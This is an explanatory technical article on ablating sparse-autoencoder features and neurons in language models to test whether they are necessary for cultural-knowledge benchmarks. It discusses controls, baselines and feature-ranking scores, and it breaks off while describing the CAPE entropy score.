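# Testing by ablation whether language-model features are necessary for culturally conditioned tasks

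## What the test does and what it is meant to show

Ablation tests what a part of a system contributes by removing it and comparing how the system behaves with and without it. In research on language models, the part is often a *feature*, which is a single neuron or a pattern of activity across many neurons that researchers treat as one unit. To study culture, some researchers look for features that respond when a text is about a particular country, switch them off, and check whether the model can still answer questions about that country. If it can't, but its other abilities are intact, they conclude that the model needed those features for cultural reasoning.

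### One question, followed through the test

The question set in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Zou, Jiao and Hu, 2026) includes "What is the most famous traditional sport in the UK?" The options are ping pong, silat, soccer and wrestling, and the expected answer is presumably soccer. If the country were Indonesia, the sensible choice would be silat, a family of Southeast Asian martial arts. The question is therefore a *culturally conditioned task*, one whose correct answer depends on which culture or country it concerns.

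Culturally conditioned tasks can test etiquette as well as trivia. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) ask what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped present (set it aside to open later) and how a person in Thailand should respond to a colleague's faulty project plan (point out the errors indirectly).

Invented numbers for the sport question can illustrate the test. The intact model gives soccer a probability of 70%, wrestling 15%, ping pong 10% and silat 5%, so it answers soccer. The experimenter then asks again, setting one feature to zero while the model computes its answer. If soccer stays near 70%, the feature had no visible effect on the answer to this question. If soccer falls to 30% and wrestling rises to 45%, the feature affected the answer, but its role isn't yet clear. It may have carried the association between the UK and soccer, or only the fact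 that the question named the UK. It may instead have helped the model choose among four lettered options, in which case the model will now do badly at multiple-choice arithmetic too.

This question can also mislead in the other direction. Soccer is the most popular sport in the world, so a model might pick it even if it ignored the country entirely. Removing a feature that represents the UK would then leave the answer unchanged, whatever the feature does elsewhere. For reasons like these, experimenters use hundreds or thousands of questions rather than drawing a conclusion from one. They compare the share of correct answers before and after the removal, against a baseline of 25% for guessing among four options.

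### The residual stream and its neurons

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. That list is the model's internal state at that position. Each layer takes the state as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, reduces one layer to a sum, which in plainer symbols is

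$$s_{\text{out}} = s_{\text{in}} + A + M,$$

where $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ are the states at one token position before and after the layer. The attention term $A$ brings in information from other positions, for instance from "UK" to the place where the answer will appear. The MLP term $M$ (for multilayer perceptron) processes each position on its own.

The running total is called the *residual stream*, an idea that a Bau Lab course page credits to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Layers pass information to later layers by adding to this shared vector, so if an experimenter subtracts something from it at layer 20, every later layer will compute from the altered version. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the vector has 3,584 numbers and passes through 42 layers (Cho, Wu and colleagues, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder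 Features Causally Necessary?*, 2026).

A neuron is a small unit inside a layer that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function and outputs a single number, its activation. Trying to find a "UK neuron" and set it to zero mostly fails, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Zhao illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

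### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*: a network with far more concepts to store than neurons can't give each concept its own neuron, so it gives each one a direction in the space of states and lets the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) established the idea with very small networks, one of which had to fit five features into two dimensions.

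*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) has a simpler case, three colours in two dimensions, and it is small enough to work through by hand. Give red, green and blue one direction each, $w_1, w_2, w_3$, all of length 1 and 120 degrees apart. If the colours have strengths $x_1, x_2, x_3$, the stored state is $h = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + x_3w_3$. To recover red, project the state onto red's direction:

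$$w_1\cdot h = x_1 + (w_1\cdot w_2)\,x_2 + (w_1\cdot w_3)\,x_3.$$

The last two terms are interference from green and blue, and the other colours have similar terms. The inner product of any two directions is $-\tfrac12$. With red alone at strength 1, the three projections are 1, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and a function that turns negative numbers into zero recovers red perfectly. With red and green both at strength 1, each has a projection of only $\tfrac12$. So the scheme works well when few concepts are present at once and gets worse as more appear together. A model can use it because most concepts are absent from most text.

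In the same example, ablating a neuron cannot remove one colour without affecting the others. If red lies along the first of the two neurons, green and blue differ only in the sign of the second. Setting the second neuron to zero leaves red untouched but makes green and blue indistinguishable. Setting the first to zero erases red but also reduces the recovered strength of green or blue, when either occurs alone, to three quarters of its original value. The same problem arises when deleting a neuron to remove "UK" from a real model, with thousands of concepts instead of three.

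### How a sparse autoencoder splits up a state

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites a state as a sum of a few active entries from a large dictionary, and each entry is an SAE feature. Take a state $a$ with $d$ numbers. The encoder turns it into a longer list $z$ with $k$ numbers, one per SAE feature:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

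ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or on at some positive strength, its *activation*. The decoder then rebuilds the state from that list:

$$\hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the *decoder direction* of one feature, which is what the feature adds to the state when it is on. In the version that Zou and colleagues describe, training minimises $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term penalises error in the copy $\hat a$, and the second penalises activity in $z$, which pushes most entries to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also stresses that without this second penalty, nothing would favour describing the state with a few features rather than thousands. The published Gemma-2-9B SAEs that Cho and colleagues analyse have 16,384 features per layer,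 while the state has 3,584 numbers.

In the colour example, a perfect SAE would have three entries, one for each direction. If red and green were both present, it would assign each a strength of 1, and subtracting red's contribution would leave green unchanged. SAE features are attractive for ablation because, in principle, they let researchers remove one concept at a time.

In real SAEs, the copy $\hat a$ never matches $a$ exactly. The difference, called the *reconstruction error*, holds whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Arif and colleagues, using public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on prompts about social norms, found that this error was larger than the variation in the state between prompts at almost every layer. The dictionary is also not unique. Zhao points out that the training objective cannot reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the training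 text. An SAE feature labelled "British culture" is therefore a hypothesis about how the model organises things, and it still needs to be tested.

### Why an active feature may do nothing

The simplest test is to see when a feature is active, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. A feature can be active on thousands of sentences about Britain and inactive elsewhere without any later layer depending on it to answer questions about Britain. It may only track the word "UK" in the input, or represent a result the model has computed by other means. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods accordingly, into those that only observe a network and those that, like ablation, change something in it to study cause and effect.

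Arif and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-27B prompts that name a country and state a false norm about it, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately, and recorded whether the model's advice still followed the documented norm. One SAE feature predicted this fairly well. It was active on 89% of the answers that resisted the false norm and on 37% of those that did not. Across 200 answers, the share that resisted was 46.2% both before and after they switched the feature off. Switching off a random feature gave 46.0%.

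A broken intervention would produce the same null result, but the feature interventions changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers, so they did affect the output. Arif and colleagues conclude that, by that depth in the model, many directions carry the response and the single feature only reflects it. The result covers one feature in one model, so removing a larger group of features together might still have mattered. But it shows that a feature being active isn't enough to conclude that the model uses it.

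### Selectivity, necessity and sufficiency

Ablation means removing or neutralising a feature while the model runs and measuring how the output changes. In the simplest SAE method, the experimenter sets the feature's activation to zero, which subtracts the feature's decoder direction, scaled by that activation, from the model's internal state. The weights do not change, so the next run can start from an intact model.

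Ablation can easily change a model's output by damaging the model in general. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in preliminary experiments, removing features that are active on a large share of all text made the model produce incoherent sentences. A model in that condition fails the sport question along with everything else, so its failure is not evidence about culture. The quantity of interest is therefore *selectivity*: how much more the ablation harms the target task than comparison tasks, beyond the effect of removing randomly chosen features. If cultural accuracy falls by 20 points and arithmetic accuracy by 19, the damage is general. If removing random features also lowers cultural accuracy by 20 points, the drop can't be attributed to the choice of features.

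*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) applies a strict version of this test to grammar. To pass, a set of features that might signal an ungrammatical sentence must meet three conditions. Removing the set must affect ungrammatical sentences more than random removal does, leave well-formed sentences nearly unchanged, and produce a larger gap between the two kinds of sentence than random removal does. The same conditions apply to culture, with questions about the UK replacing the ungrammatical sentences and a suitable comparison task replacing the well-formed ones.

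A feature is *necessary* for a task if the model would not perform the task without it. It is *sufficient* if adding it is enough to produce the behaviour, which researchers test by steering (adding the feature's direction to the model's state). A feature can easily be one without being the other. Whatever lets a model pick among lettered options may be necessary for the sport question as posed, but it won't supply the answer. A direction that makes the model say "soccer" whenever someone turns it up is sufficient for that output, though the intact model may normally produce it another way. Zhao limits both terms to the conditions of the experiment, because ablation is evidence of necessity only on the prompts tested, and a different feature might compensate on others.

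### The older practice of lesion studies

The reasoning is much older than language models. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca described a patient who understood much of what people said to him but could say little except the syllable "tan". After the man died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe and inferred that the region supported speech. The inference was persuasive because so many of the man's other abilities had survived. Neuropsychologists later wanted stronger evidence, ideally from a pair of patients, one who had lost ability A but kept B and another who had lost B but kept A. A single patient who had lost only A might just show that A is harder than B.

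Researchers have also applied the method to artificial networks. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a small network to map written words to meanings, then damaged it. The network made reading errors like those of some brain-injured patients. Damage in different places produced a similar mixture of errors, so the errors may not show where the damage is. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues deleted units from image classifiers and found that a unit's preference for one class of image poorly predicted how much deleting it reduced performance.

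Both of those examples are old, and the networks were tiny or of another kind. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka still count neuroscience among the inspirations for current work on the internals of AI models. Experimenters now have much more control than Broca, who could study only the damage that disease had done. In a language model, they can remove exactly the part they choose, restore it fully a moment later, and test the same lesion on ten thousand questions.

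### Three questions for any result

An ablation may not remove exactly what the experimenters intended. A feature labelled "UK" may detect only the country's name. A neuron may carry other concepts along with the intended one, and an SAE may have left some of the relevant information in its reconstruction error.

Judging whether the damage was selective requires both the comparison tasks and the random-feature control, even if performance on cultural questions drops a lot.

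Zou and colleagues call ten features at one layer necessary because removing them lowered accuracy from about 0.57 to 0.31. Cho and colleagues make a narrower claim about a much simpler kind of feature, one that responds to a single word. Deleting such features lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, but they claim necessity only "under zero-ablation at the measured readouts". Even that depended on who had trained the SAE. With the LlamaScope family, the word recovered to within a factor of two of its old rank 96–98% of the time, while features from two other families were harder to replace. If necessity depends on the choice of SAE even for single-word features, a claim about a whole culture should at least name the SAE, the layer and the questions it rests on.

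## Choosing the cultural task and the comparison tasks

An experimenter can take cultural questions from several existing benchmarks, which differ in content, scoring method and how well a model could do by guessing.

### What the benchmarks ask

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of everyday knowledge about 16 countries and regions. People from each place wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" The team discarded questions that could apply to only one country, then replaced "your country" with each country's name, so that every country has the same questions. Usually five native speakers per country answered them. In the short-answer version, a model's reply is correct if it matches any of those answers. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the most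 common local answer, and the three wrong ones come from other countries' answers to the same question. For the UK snack question, one set of options is cookie, egg, fruit and jelly.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, ran ablations on six models with BLEnD and three other benchmarks. CulturalBench has about 1,230 four-option questions on 45 countries. NormAd has about 2,630 short stories about everyday situations in 75 countries, and the model must judge whether a character's behaviour is acceptable there, answering yes, no or neutral. (One of the four instructions that Yamamoto and colleagues used with NormAd told the model not to bring in outside knowledge, which is odd for a test of what the model has learned about a country.)

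WorldValuesBench uses questions from the World Values Survey. A survey item of this kind, which *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) gives as an example, is "How important is religion in your life?", with answers from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). Yamamoto and colleagues told the model to answer as a person from a given country and scored how close it came to that country's most common answer:

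$$\text{score} = 100\times\left(1-\frac{|a-p|}{d}\right).$$

Here $a$ is the country's most common answer, $p$ is the model's answer, and $d$ is the largest distance from $a$ to any option. If $a=1$ on the four-point scale, the four answers score 100, 67, 33 and 0, so random guessing averages 50.

This partial credit makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose the most common answer is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in equal numbers of countries, and a model always answers 2. It scores 67, 100, 50 and 33 on the four groups, an average of 62.5, without using the country. The six intact models scored between 58 and 65. The comparison is rough, because the real survey has scales of other lengths and its answers aren't spread evenly. Still, a score in the sixties is weak evidence that a model takes the country into account.

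| Benchmark | What the model does | Chance level | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, multiple choice | Picks the most common local answer from four | 25% | 58–66% |
| CulturalBench | Picks the correct answer from four | 25% | 71–81% |
| NormAd | Judges behaviour as acceptable, unacceptable or neutral | 33% | 48–60% |
| WorldValuesBench | Predicts a country's most common survey answer | about 50 points | 58–65 points |
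| CultureLens | Picks which of two actions fits a local norm | 50% | 76–87% |

Arif and colleagues built the benchmark in the last row, which includes the wrapped present in Indonesia and the faulty project plan in Thailand. It has 9,261 scenarios for 75 countries. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to national customs, and a language model turned each norm into a situation, a question and two possible actions. Three people rated how well a sample of the scenarios reflected the documented norms, and the average was 4.79 out of 5. Because they compared the scenarios with the Atlas, their ratings don't show whether the Atlas is right about each country.

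### Knowledge, norms and values

BLEnD and CulturalBench test knowledge of what people in a country do. NormAd and CultureLens test norms, meaning what people there expect of each other. WorldValuesBench tests values, or what people say matters to them. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on another. For example, it might have learned that Indonesians often eat rice at breakfast but not how a host should treat a gift.

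Arif and colleagues have some evidence that values and norms contribute different things. On 3,495 scenarios, they gave models the country, a sentence about the value at stake (such as the importance of not offending others), or both, and let them answer freely. Depending on the model, 61% to 75% of answers fitted the documented norm with only the value sentence, 63% to 77% with only the country, and 76% to 89% with both. A value indicates what matters in a situation but often not what to do about it. So if removing a feature lowers BLEnD scores, that is evidence about everyday knowledge, and any claim about "cultural values" would need another benchmark.

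### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

All five benchmarks assign culture mainly by country, which hides differences between regions, generations and communities. BLEnD separates out West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria. But even within one country or region, the most popular answer to a BLEnD question got an average of only 3.16 votes from five annotators, and Myung and colleagues note that the annotators sometimes came from the same locality. A model can therefore lose a point for an answer that many people in the country would give.

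Answers from different places also overlap. Those from Indonesia and West Java shared more words than almost any other pair, as did those from the US and the UK. Most of the wrong GPT-4 answers about North Korea that Myung and colleagues examined reflected a South Korean perspective. If removing a "South Korea" feature also lowers scores on North Korea, the feature may be less specific than its label suggests, or the two sets of questions may have similar answers.

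### The same question with and without the country

Some questions in a cultural benchmark can be answered correctly even if the country isn't named. Choosing the most polite answer may be enough, or the right answer may be the same almost everywhere, such as soccer for a question about a popular sport. To find out how much of a model's score depends on the country, an experimenter can ask each question with and without the country's name and compare the scores.

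CultureLens makes this easy because the situation never names the country. A separate sentence does, for example "This interaction takes place in Indonesia", and the experimenter can delete it and leave everything else unchanged. Arif and colleagues ran all 9,261 scenarios both ways, with these results in percent:

| Model | Two options, no country | Two options, country named | Open answers, no country | Open answers, country named |
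|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9 | 75.6 | 43.7 | 58.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 83.7 | 40.4 | 63.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 75.9 | 87.3 | 51.9 | 74.5 |

With two options, naming the country adds only 5.7 points for Llama, 5.9 for Gemma and 11.4 for Qwen. Llama scores 75.6% when the country is named, 25.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and the country accounts for 22% of that margin. The share is 18% for Gemma and 31% for Qwen. The models would get most of their correct two-option answers right without being told where the scene takes place. Naming the country adds much more in open answers, with gains of 14.5 points for Llama, 22.8 for Gemma and 22.6 for Qwen.

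The gain also differs between countries, because a model that isn't told the country still answers according to some default. Without the country sentence, the share of open answers that fitted the local norm was 22 to 26 percentage points higher for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US than for the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced that gap to between 7 and 9 points. This is a problem for testing a "UK" feature, because naming the UK changes relatively few answers.

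Other studies write the no-country prompt differently. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* has a generic version that tells the model to answer as a human respondent. The equivalent prompt in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) tells it to answer "without adopting a culture or persona". Both add an instruction that could affect the answer. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which studies demographic groups within a population, leaves out the line describing the group and treats the result both as a baseline and as a measure of the model's default perspective. Deleting one line is probably the best choice for an ablation, since it changes the prompt least.

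The language of the question may also hint at a country. But Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) found in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that models often give English-centred answers even when writing in another language. Stating the cultural context improved local accuracy by more than 10% in most of the models they tested. A question in Korean without the word "Korea" is thus somewhere between naming the country and giving no hint of one, so an English version gives a cleaner no-country score.

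### The no-country score as an expected floor

If an ablation only stops the model from using the country, it should lower the model's score to the no-country score and no further, because the model should then answer as if nobody had named the country. This is an inference from Arif and colleagues' scores; they don't make the argument themselves.

For Llama on the two-option questions, that means a drop from 75.6% to about 69.9%. If the score falls to 55%, the total drop is 20.6 points, and losing the country can explain only 5.7 of them. The other 14.9 points probably come from damage to something else, perhaps the ability to understand the situation or compare two options. An experimenter who took the 50% chance level as the floor would wrongly conclude that the ablation had removed 80% of the model's "cultural ability".

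One way a score could fall below the floor without general damage is if the ablation makes the model treat one country as another. The model would then give confident wrong answers and could score lower than it does when no country is named. Something similar happened when Arif and colleagues told the models a false norm. Accuracy on two-option questions fell to between 29% and 44%, below the 50% expected by chance. With BLEnD, the experimenter can check for this confusion because each wrong option comes from another country's answers. If the new errors mostly match one country, the model has probably confused that country with the one in the question.

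The other possibility is that the ablation damages the model's default answers. The no-country score already reflects cultural knowledge, mostly about English-speaking countries, so a feature that supports it could be cultural even if it plays no part in reading the country's name. The experimenter can check for this by also running the ablation on the no-country questions. If that score stays at 69.9%, the default is intact. If it falls, the ablation has affected something the model uses whether or not the question names a country, and the comparison tasks are needed to determine whether that something is cultural.

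Detecting a small gap takes many questions. With 9,261 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about half a point, so a gain of 5.7 points is easy to detect, but with 200 questions the standard error is more than three points. Another option is to keep only the questions that the model gets right with the country and wrong without it, so that the expected floor is close to zero. Some questions would pass that filter by luck, so it is safer to select them with one wording of the prompt and test them with another.

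### How the wrong options set the floor

The floor depends heavily on where the wrong options come from. In the sport question, for example, each of the four options could be the right answer for exactly one of four countries. If the question is asked once for each country, a model that ignores the country gives the same answer every time and is right exactly once. It scores 25%, which is the chance level, even if it has a strong default.

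CultureLens is far from this design. Its wrong option is the action that would follow if the norm were reversed, and the instructions for generating the scenarios allow that action to be impolite. A model can often reject an impolite option without any information about the country, which is presumably why the no-country scores are 70% to 78% rather than 50%. The values data fit this explanation, because adding a sentence about the value at stake raised scores least, by 2 to 6 points, when the value was avoiding offence to others, which is close to what the models already recommend.

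BLEnD should have a lower floor, because its wrong options are correct answers for other countries. But it doesn't reuse the same four options across a matched set of four countries, and some answers are popular in many places. The experimenter therefore has to measure the floor on the questions used in the test, separately for each country.

### Whether naming a country works as a placebo

Adding any sentence to a prompt can change the answer, so part of the difference between the two conditions might be unrelated to culture. In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) prompted four models with culturally sensitive cues and with cues that should be irrelevant to culture. They used two datasets in which culture should matter and two in which it should not, including the exam-question set MMLU in the second pair. The answers of every model except GPT-4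 varied significantly on both kinds of dataset.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports a similar test with demographic descriptions. Some irrelevant additions changed the models' ratings more than the demographic descriptions did. However, the changes from demographic descriptions were more systematic than those from irrelevant additions, which followed no clear pattern.

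The direction of change therefore matters more than the amount. In CultureLens, naming the country raised the share of open answers that fitted the local norm in at least 74 of the 75 countries for each model. The gain was also larger for countries further from the models' default, even among those outside the English-speaking group. Random disturbance is unlikely to produce either pattern. But those two studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so a placebo is still worth adding, and it is easy to add. The experimenter replaces the country sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as "This interaction takes place on a Thursday", and uses that score as the floor.

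The finding about MMLU also affects comparison tasks. If cultural questions include a country and comparison questions do not, an ablation might appear selective because it changes how the model responds to any mention of a country. Adding the same country sentence before some comparison questions would show whether this is happening.

### Comparison tasks with cultural content

Yamamoto and colleagues used three standard comparison tasks. CommonsenseQA has five-option questions about everyday life. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in MRPC it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Yamamoto and colleagues also wrote a reading test in which the answer is always a country named in the passage.

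Two of the standard tasks contain items that arguably depend on culture. Yamamoto and colleagues disabled neurons chosen for their role in cultural questions, and scores on CommonsenseQA dropped moderately. They then found that the task includes the question "What island country is ferret popular?", whose expected answer is Great Britain. In QNLI, where scores also fell in some tests, they found a question about the first major city on the Rhine. They suggest that these declines may reflect lost cultural knowledge rather than general damage.

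Cultural questions may explain some of the drop, but how much depends on how many the test contains. In Gemma-3-12B, CommonsenseQA accuracy fell by 4.6 points, so about one question in twenty would have to be cultural, which is plausible. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell by 25 points, against 4 for random neurons, so cultural questions would have to make up at least a fifth of the test to explain the difference. The Rhine question is closer to geography than to culture, and QNLI supplies the sentence that the model needs. Labelling the cultural questions before the ablation and reporting the score with and without them would settle this.

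### Matching format and difficulty

The comparison task should match the cultural task in everything except culture. If the ablation disables whatever the model uses to choose among lettered options, accuracy on BLEnD will fall, but accuracy on QNLI and MRPC may not, because their answers are 0 or 1. The QNLI and MRPC prompts also contain everything the model needs to answer, whereas BLEnD questions require it to recall the answer. A drop on BLEnD alone could therefore mean that the ablation damaged recall in general. CommonsenseQA is a better match because it also has lettered options and requires knowledge that isn't in the prompt.

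Difficulty matters for the same reason neuropsychologists wanted pairs of patients. On the reading test with country names, the models scored almost 100% before and after the ablation. Scores that high could hide considerable damage. If a model gives the right option a probability of 99% and the ablation reduces it to 70%, accuracy doesn't change. On a harder question, where the right option leads by 45% to 40%, a much smaller loss makes the answer wrong. Ideally, the intact model should be equally far above chance on both tasks, with similar probabilities for the right answer. The stated chance level can also be misleading. Roughly two thirds of the MRPC pairs mean the same thing, so a model that always answered "yes" would get about 67%, not 50%.

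One ready-made pair comes from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU that Singh and colleagues released in 2024, in which some questions are labelled culturally sensitive and others culturally agnostic. Both sets consist of four-option exam questions, so the format matches. The subjects don't match as well, since science and mathematics questions tend to be agnostic while history and law questions tend to be sensitive. A question that needs cultural knowledge also isn't necessarily culturally conditioned. For example, the correct answer to a question about a US Supreme Court ruling is the same for every country. The pair is more useful for detecting general damage to factual recall than for testing whether the model adapts its answer to a country.

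Two other comparisons are easy to build from the cultural questions. One removes the country from each question but keeps the same topic, options and length. The other uses questions about non-cultural facts, such as a country's capital or neighbours, which require the model to recognise the country and recall something about it. If an ablation lowers scores on the cultural questions but not on the questions about capitals, the feature isn't simply detecting the country's name.

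### Multiple choice, open answers and perplexity

Multiple choice is easy to score and has a known chance level, but it tests whether a model can recognize the right answer rather than produce it. In scenarios where a model, given the country, picked the right option of two, Arif and colleagues found that its open answer to the same question fitted the norm in only 65% of cases for Llama, 69% for Gemma and 81% for Qwen. Open answers also depend more on the country, which gives an ablation more room to show an effect. An experimenter who uses multiple choice can record the probability of every option, as *LLM-as-a-Demographic* does for five-point ratings, instead of counting correct choices. This detects damage too small to change the model's choice.

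Scoring open answers is harder. Arif and colleagues used two language models as judges, which agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time. Under their rules, a reply with no usable answer is scored as only partially aligned with the norm, which doesn't count as a success. This is reasonable for an intact model, but after an ablation, incoherent text lowers the "cultural" score. The experimenter should therefore count unusable replies separately.

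BLEnD's short answers can be scored without a judge, but some scores start too low for ablation to reduce them much. The models that Myung and colleagues tested averaged 79% on questions about the US in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Ablation could lower the Ethiopian average by at most 12 points, and the result would also depend on how well the model handles Amharic.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens, where the model gives the $i$-th token probability $p_i$, it is

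$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right),$$

so a model that gives every token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. It needs no questions or answer options and responds to small changes, but it mixes culture with language. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment by Namazifard and Galke, who had used perplexity to look for culture neurons with texts in six languages. Disabling the neurons for one culture raised perplexity most on texts from that culture, as expected. Yet scores on BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd, with questions in English, barely changed. After the removal of neurons that also responded to the language, only 60 of 412 neurons were left for Danish and 80 of 477 for German, and disabling those had little effect even on perplexity. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the original neurons dealt with language. They used a chat-tuned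 version of the model where Namazifard and Galke had used the base version, so the two experiments aren't identical.

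## Choosing which features to remove

Language models have too many features to test by removing them one at a time. Yamamoto and colleagues considered about 1.13 million neurons in Gemma-3-12B, and removing each in turn on their 12,701 selection questions would take more than 14 billion runs of the model. Researchers therefore rank features by a score that takes little compute and remove the ones at the top. These scores have different flaws, but all tend to be high for features that only detect the country's name.

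### Differences in activation

Zou and colleagues rank SAE features by how active they are on questions about 14 cultures, with about 1,500 questions for each. For a feature $s$ and a culture $C$, let $\mu_s^C$ be the feature's mean activation on questions that name $C$, and let $\gamma_s^C$ be the average of its means for the other 13 cultures. The *culture-specificity score* is the difference,

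$$\nu_s^C = \mu_s^C - \gamma_s^C.$$

A second score, the *culture-injection effect*, compares the same questions with and without the country's name:

$$\Delta_s^C = \mu_s^C - \mu_s^{\text{w/o }C}.$$

Zou and colleagues treat a feature as culture-selective if its specificity score and injection effect are both large. A feature that is active on questions about any country should have a specificity score near zero. A feature that responds to a question's topic should have an injection effect near zero, because removing the country's name leaves the topic unchanged.

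An invented example with three countries and three features shows what the two scores can't distinguish. The first four numeric columns are mean activations, and the scores are for the UK.

| Feature | UK | Indonesia | South Korea | UK questions without the name | Specificity | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the name "UK" | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| British everyday life | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
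| Sport | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores correctly rule out the sport feature. But the name detector ties with the everyday-life feature on both scores, even though the detector contains no knowledge about Britain. Adding questions or countries would not break the tie, because naming the country activates both features.

In practice the name detector will often score highest. Every question about the UK contains the name, so the detector is always active on them, while a feature for British food is active only on questions about food. If the food feature reaches 12 on one question in six and is off for the rest, its mean is only 2. The scores also use raw units of activation. A feature that averages 50 on UK questions and 44 on all others also has a specificity score of 6, though it hardly distinguishes the UK from anywhere else. Dividing the score by the feature's standard deviation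 would correct for this.

Zou and colleagues plot activations to show that feature 7016 at layer 20 is far more active on questions about China than on the other questions, and they take this as proof that the specificity score is correct. This is circular because the score is itself a difference in activation. The plot would look the same if the feature responded only to the word "China".

It is also unclear which ranking they used for the ablation. To steer the model, they choose features that do well on both scores, but they say the ablation targets the features with the "highest activation magnitudes". If that means activation alone, the sport feature in the table would come first.

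### Mutual information with the country

Another option is to measure how well a feature predicts the country. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, do this with statements about 22 countries, such as that maple syrup is popular in Canada. They use the selected features for steering rather than ablation, but the same ranking would serve for either. For each statement they record the feature's highest activation on any token, because the cultural content may be in only one or two words. They then compute the mutual information between that activation $A$ and the country label $C$:

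$$I(A;C) = \sum_{a,c} P(a,c)\,\log\frac{P(a,c)}{P(a)\,P(c)}.$$

The mutual information between a feature's activation and the country is the average amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the country. It is zero if the feature behaves the same way for every country. Khanuja and colleagues add features from the top of the ranking until the selected features account for a tenth of the total mutual information, so they select fewer features when the information is concentrated in a few of them.

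Mutual information is not affected by a feature's scale, but it favours name detectors even more strongly. Suppose three countries have equally many statements and each feature is either on or off. A detector that is on for every UK statement and no others has 0.92 bits of mutual information. A knowledge feature that is on for half of the UK statements and no others has 0.32 bits. Mutual information also has no sign, so a feature that is on for every statement except the UK ones gets 0.92 bits too. Khanuja and colleagues found features somewhat like this, including one for British identity that was much less active than average on statements about East Asia.

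They noticed the problem with names in their own data. Half of their statements came from CANDLE, a collection of web sentences that all mention the country. They had GPT-4.1 write the other half without country names, nationalities, cities or famous landmarks. When they selected features in Gemma-2-2B with the CANDLE sentences alone, 14.11% of the features came from layer 0, where the model has barely begun to process the text. With both halves, the share was 0.17%. The highest-ranked features were largely the same in the two selections, but only 888 of the 4,473 features chosen with CANDLE alone were also chosen with both halves.

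Adding statements without names reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The features that Khanuja and colleagues list for Gemma-2-9B still include a layer-3 feature for the word "Indian" and a layer-1 feature for "American". An experimenter could drop the names, because the model's internal state would still contain plenty of information about the country. A simple classifier trained on Gemma-2-9B's internal states identified the country from statements with the names removed, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 53.2%, compared with about 4.5% for guessing.

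Even without names, the score reflects whatever topics are common in text about a country. The features most distinctive of Russia were mostly about sanctions and international relations, while those for France, Italy and India included some about the national cuisine. A sanctions feature is a good clue that a statement is about Russia, but there is little reason to expect that removing it would affect the model's answer to a question about Russian breakfasts.

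### Activation-probability entropy

The method that Yamamoto and colleagues tried to repeat with perplexity starts from how often a neuron is active rather than how strongly. Tang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as language activation probability entropy (LAPE), to find neurons for particular languages. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, adapted it to cultures as CAPE.

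For each neuron, let $q^m$ be the share of tokens in text from culture $m$ on which its activation is above zero. Dividing by the sum over all cultures gives proportions $\tilde q^m$ that add up to 1, and the score is their entropy:

$$\tilde q^m = \frac{q^m}{\sum_{m'} q^{m'}},\qquad \text{CAPE} = -\sum_m \tilde q^m \log \tilde q^m.$$

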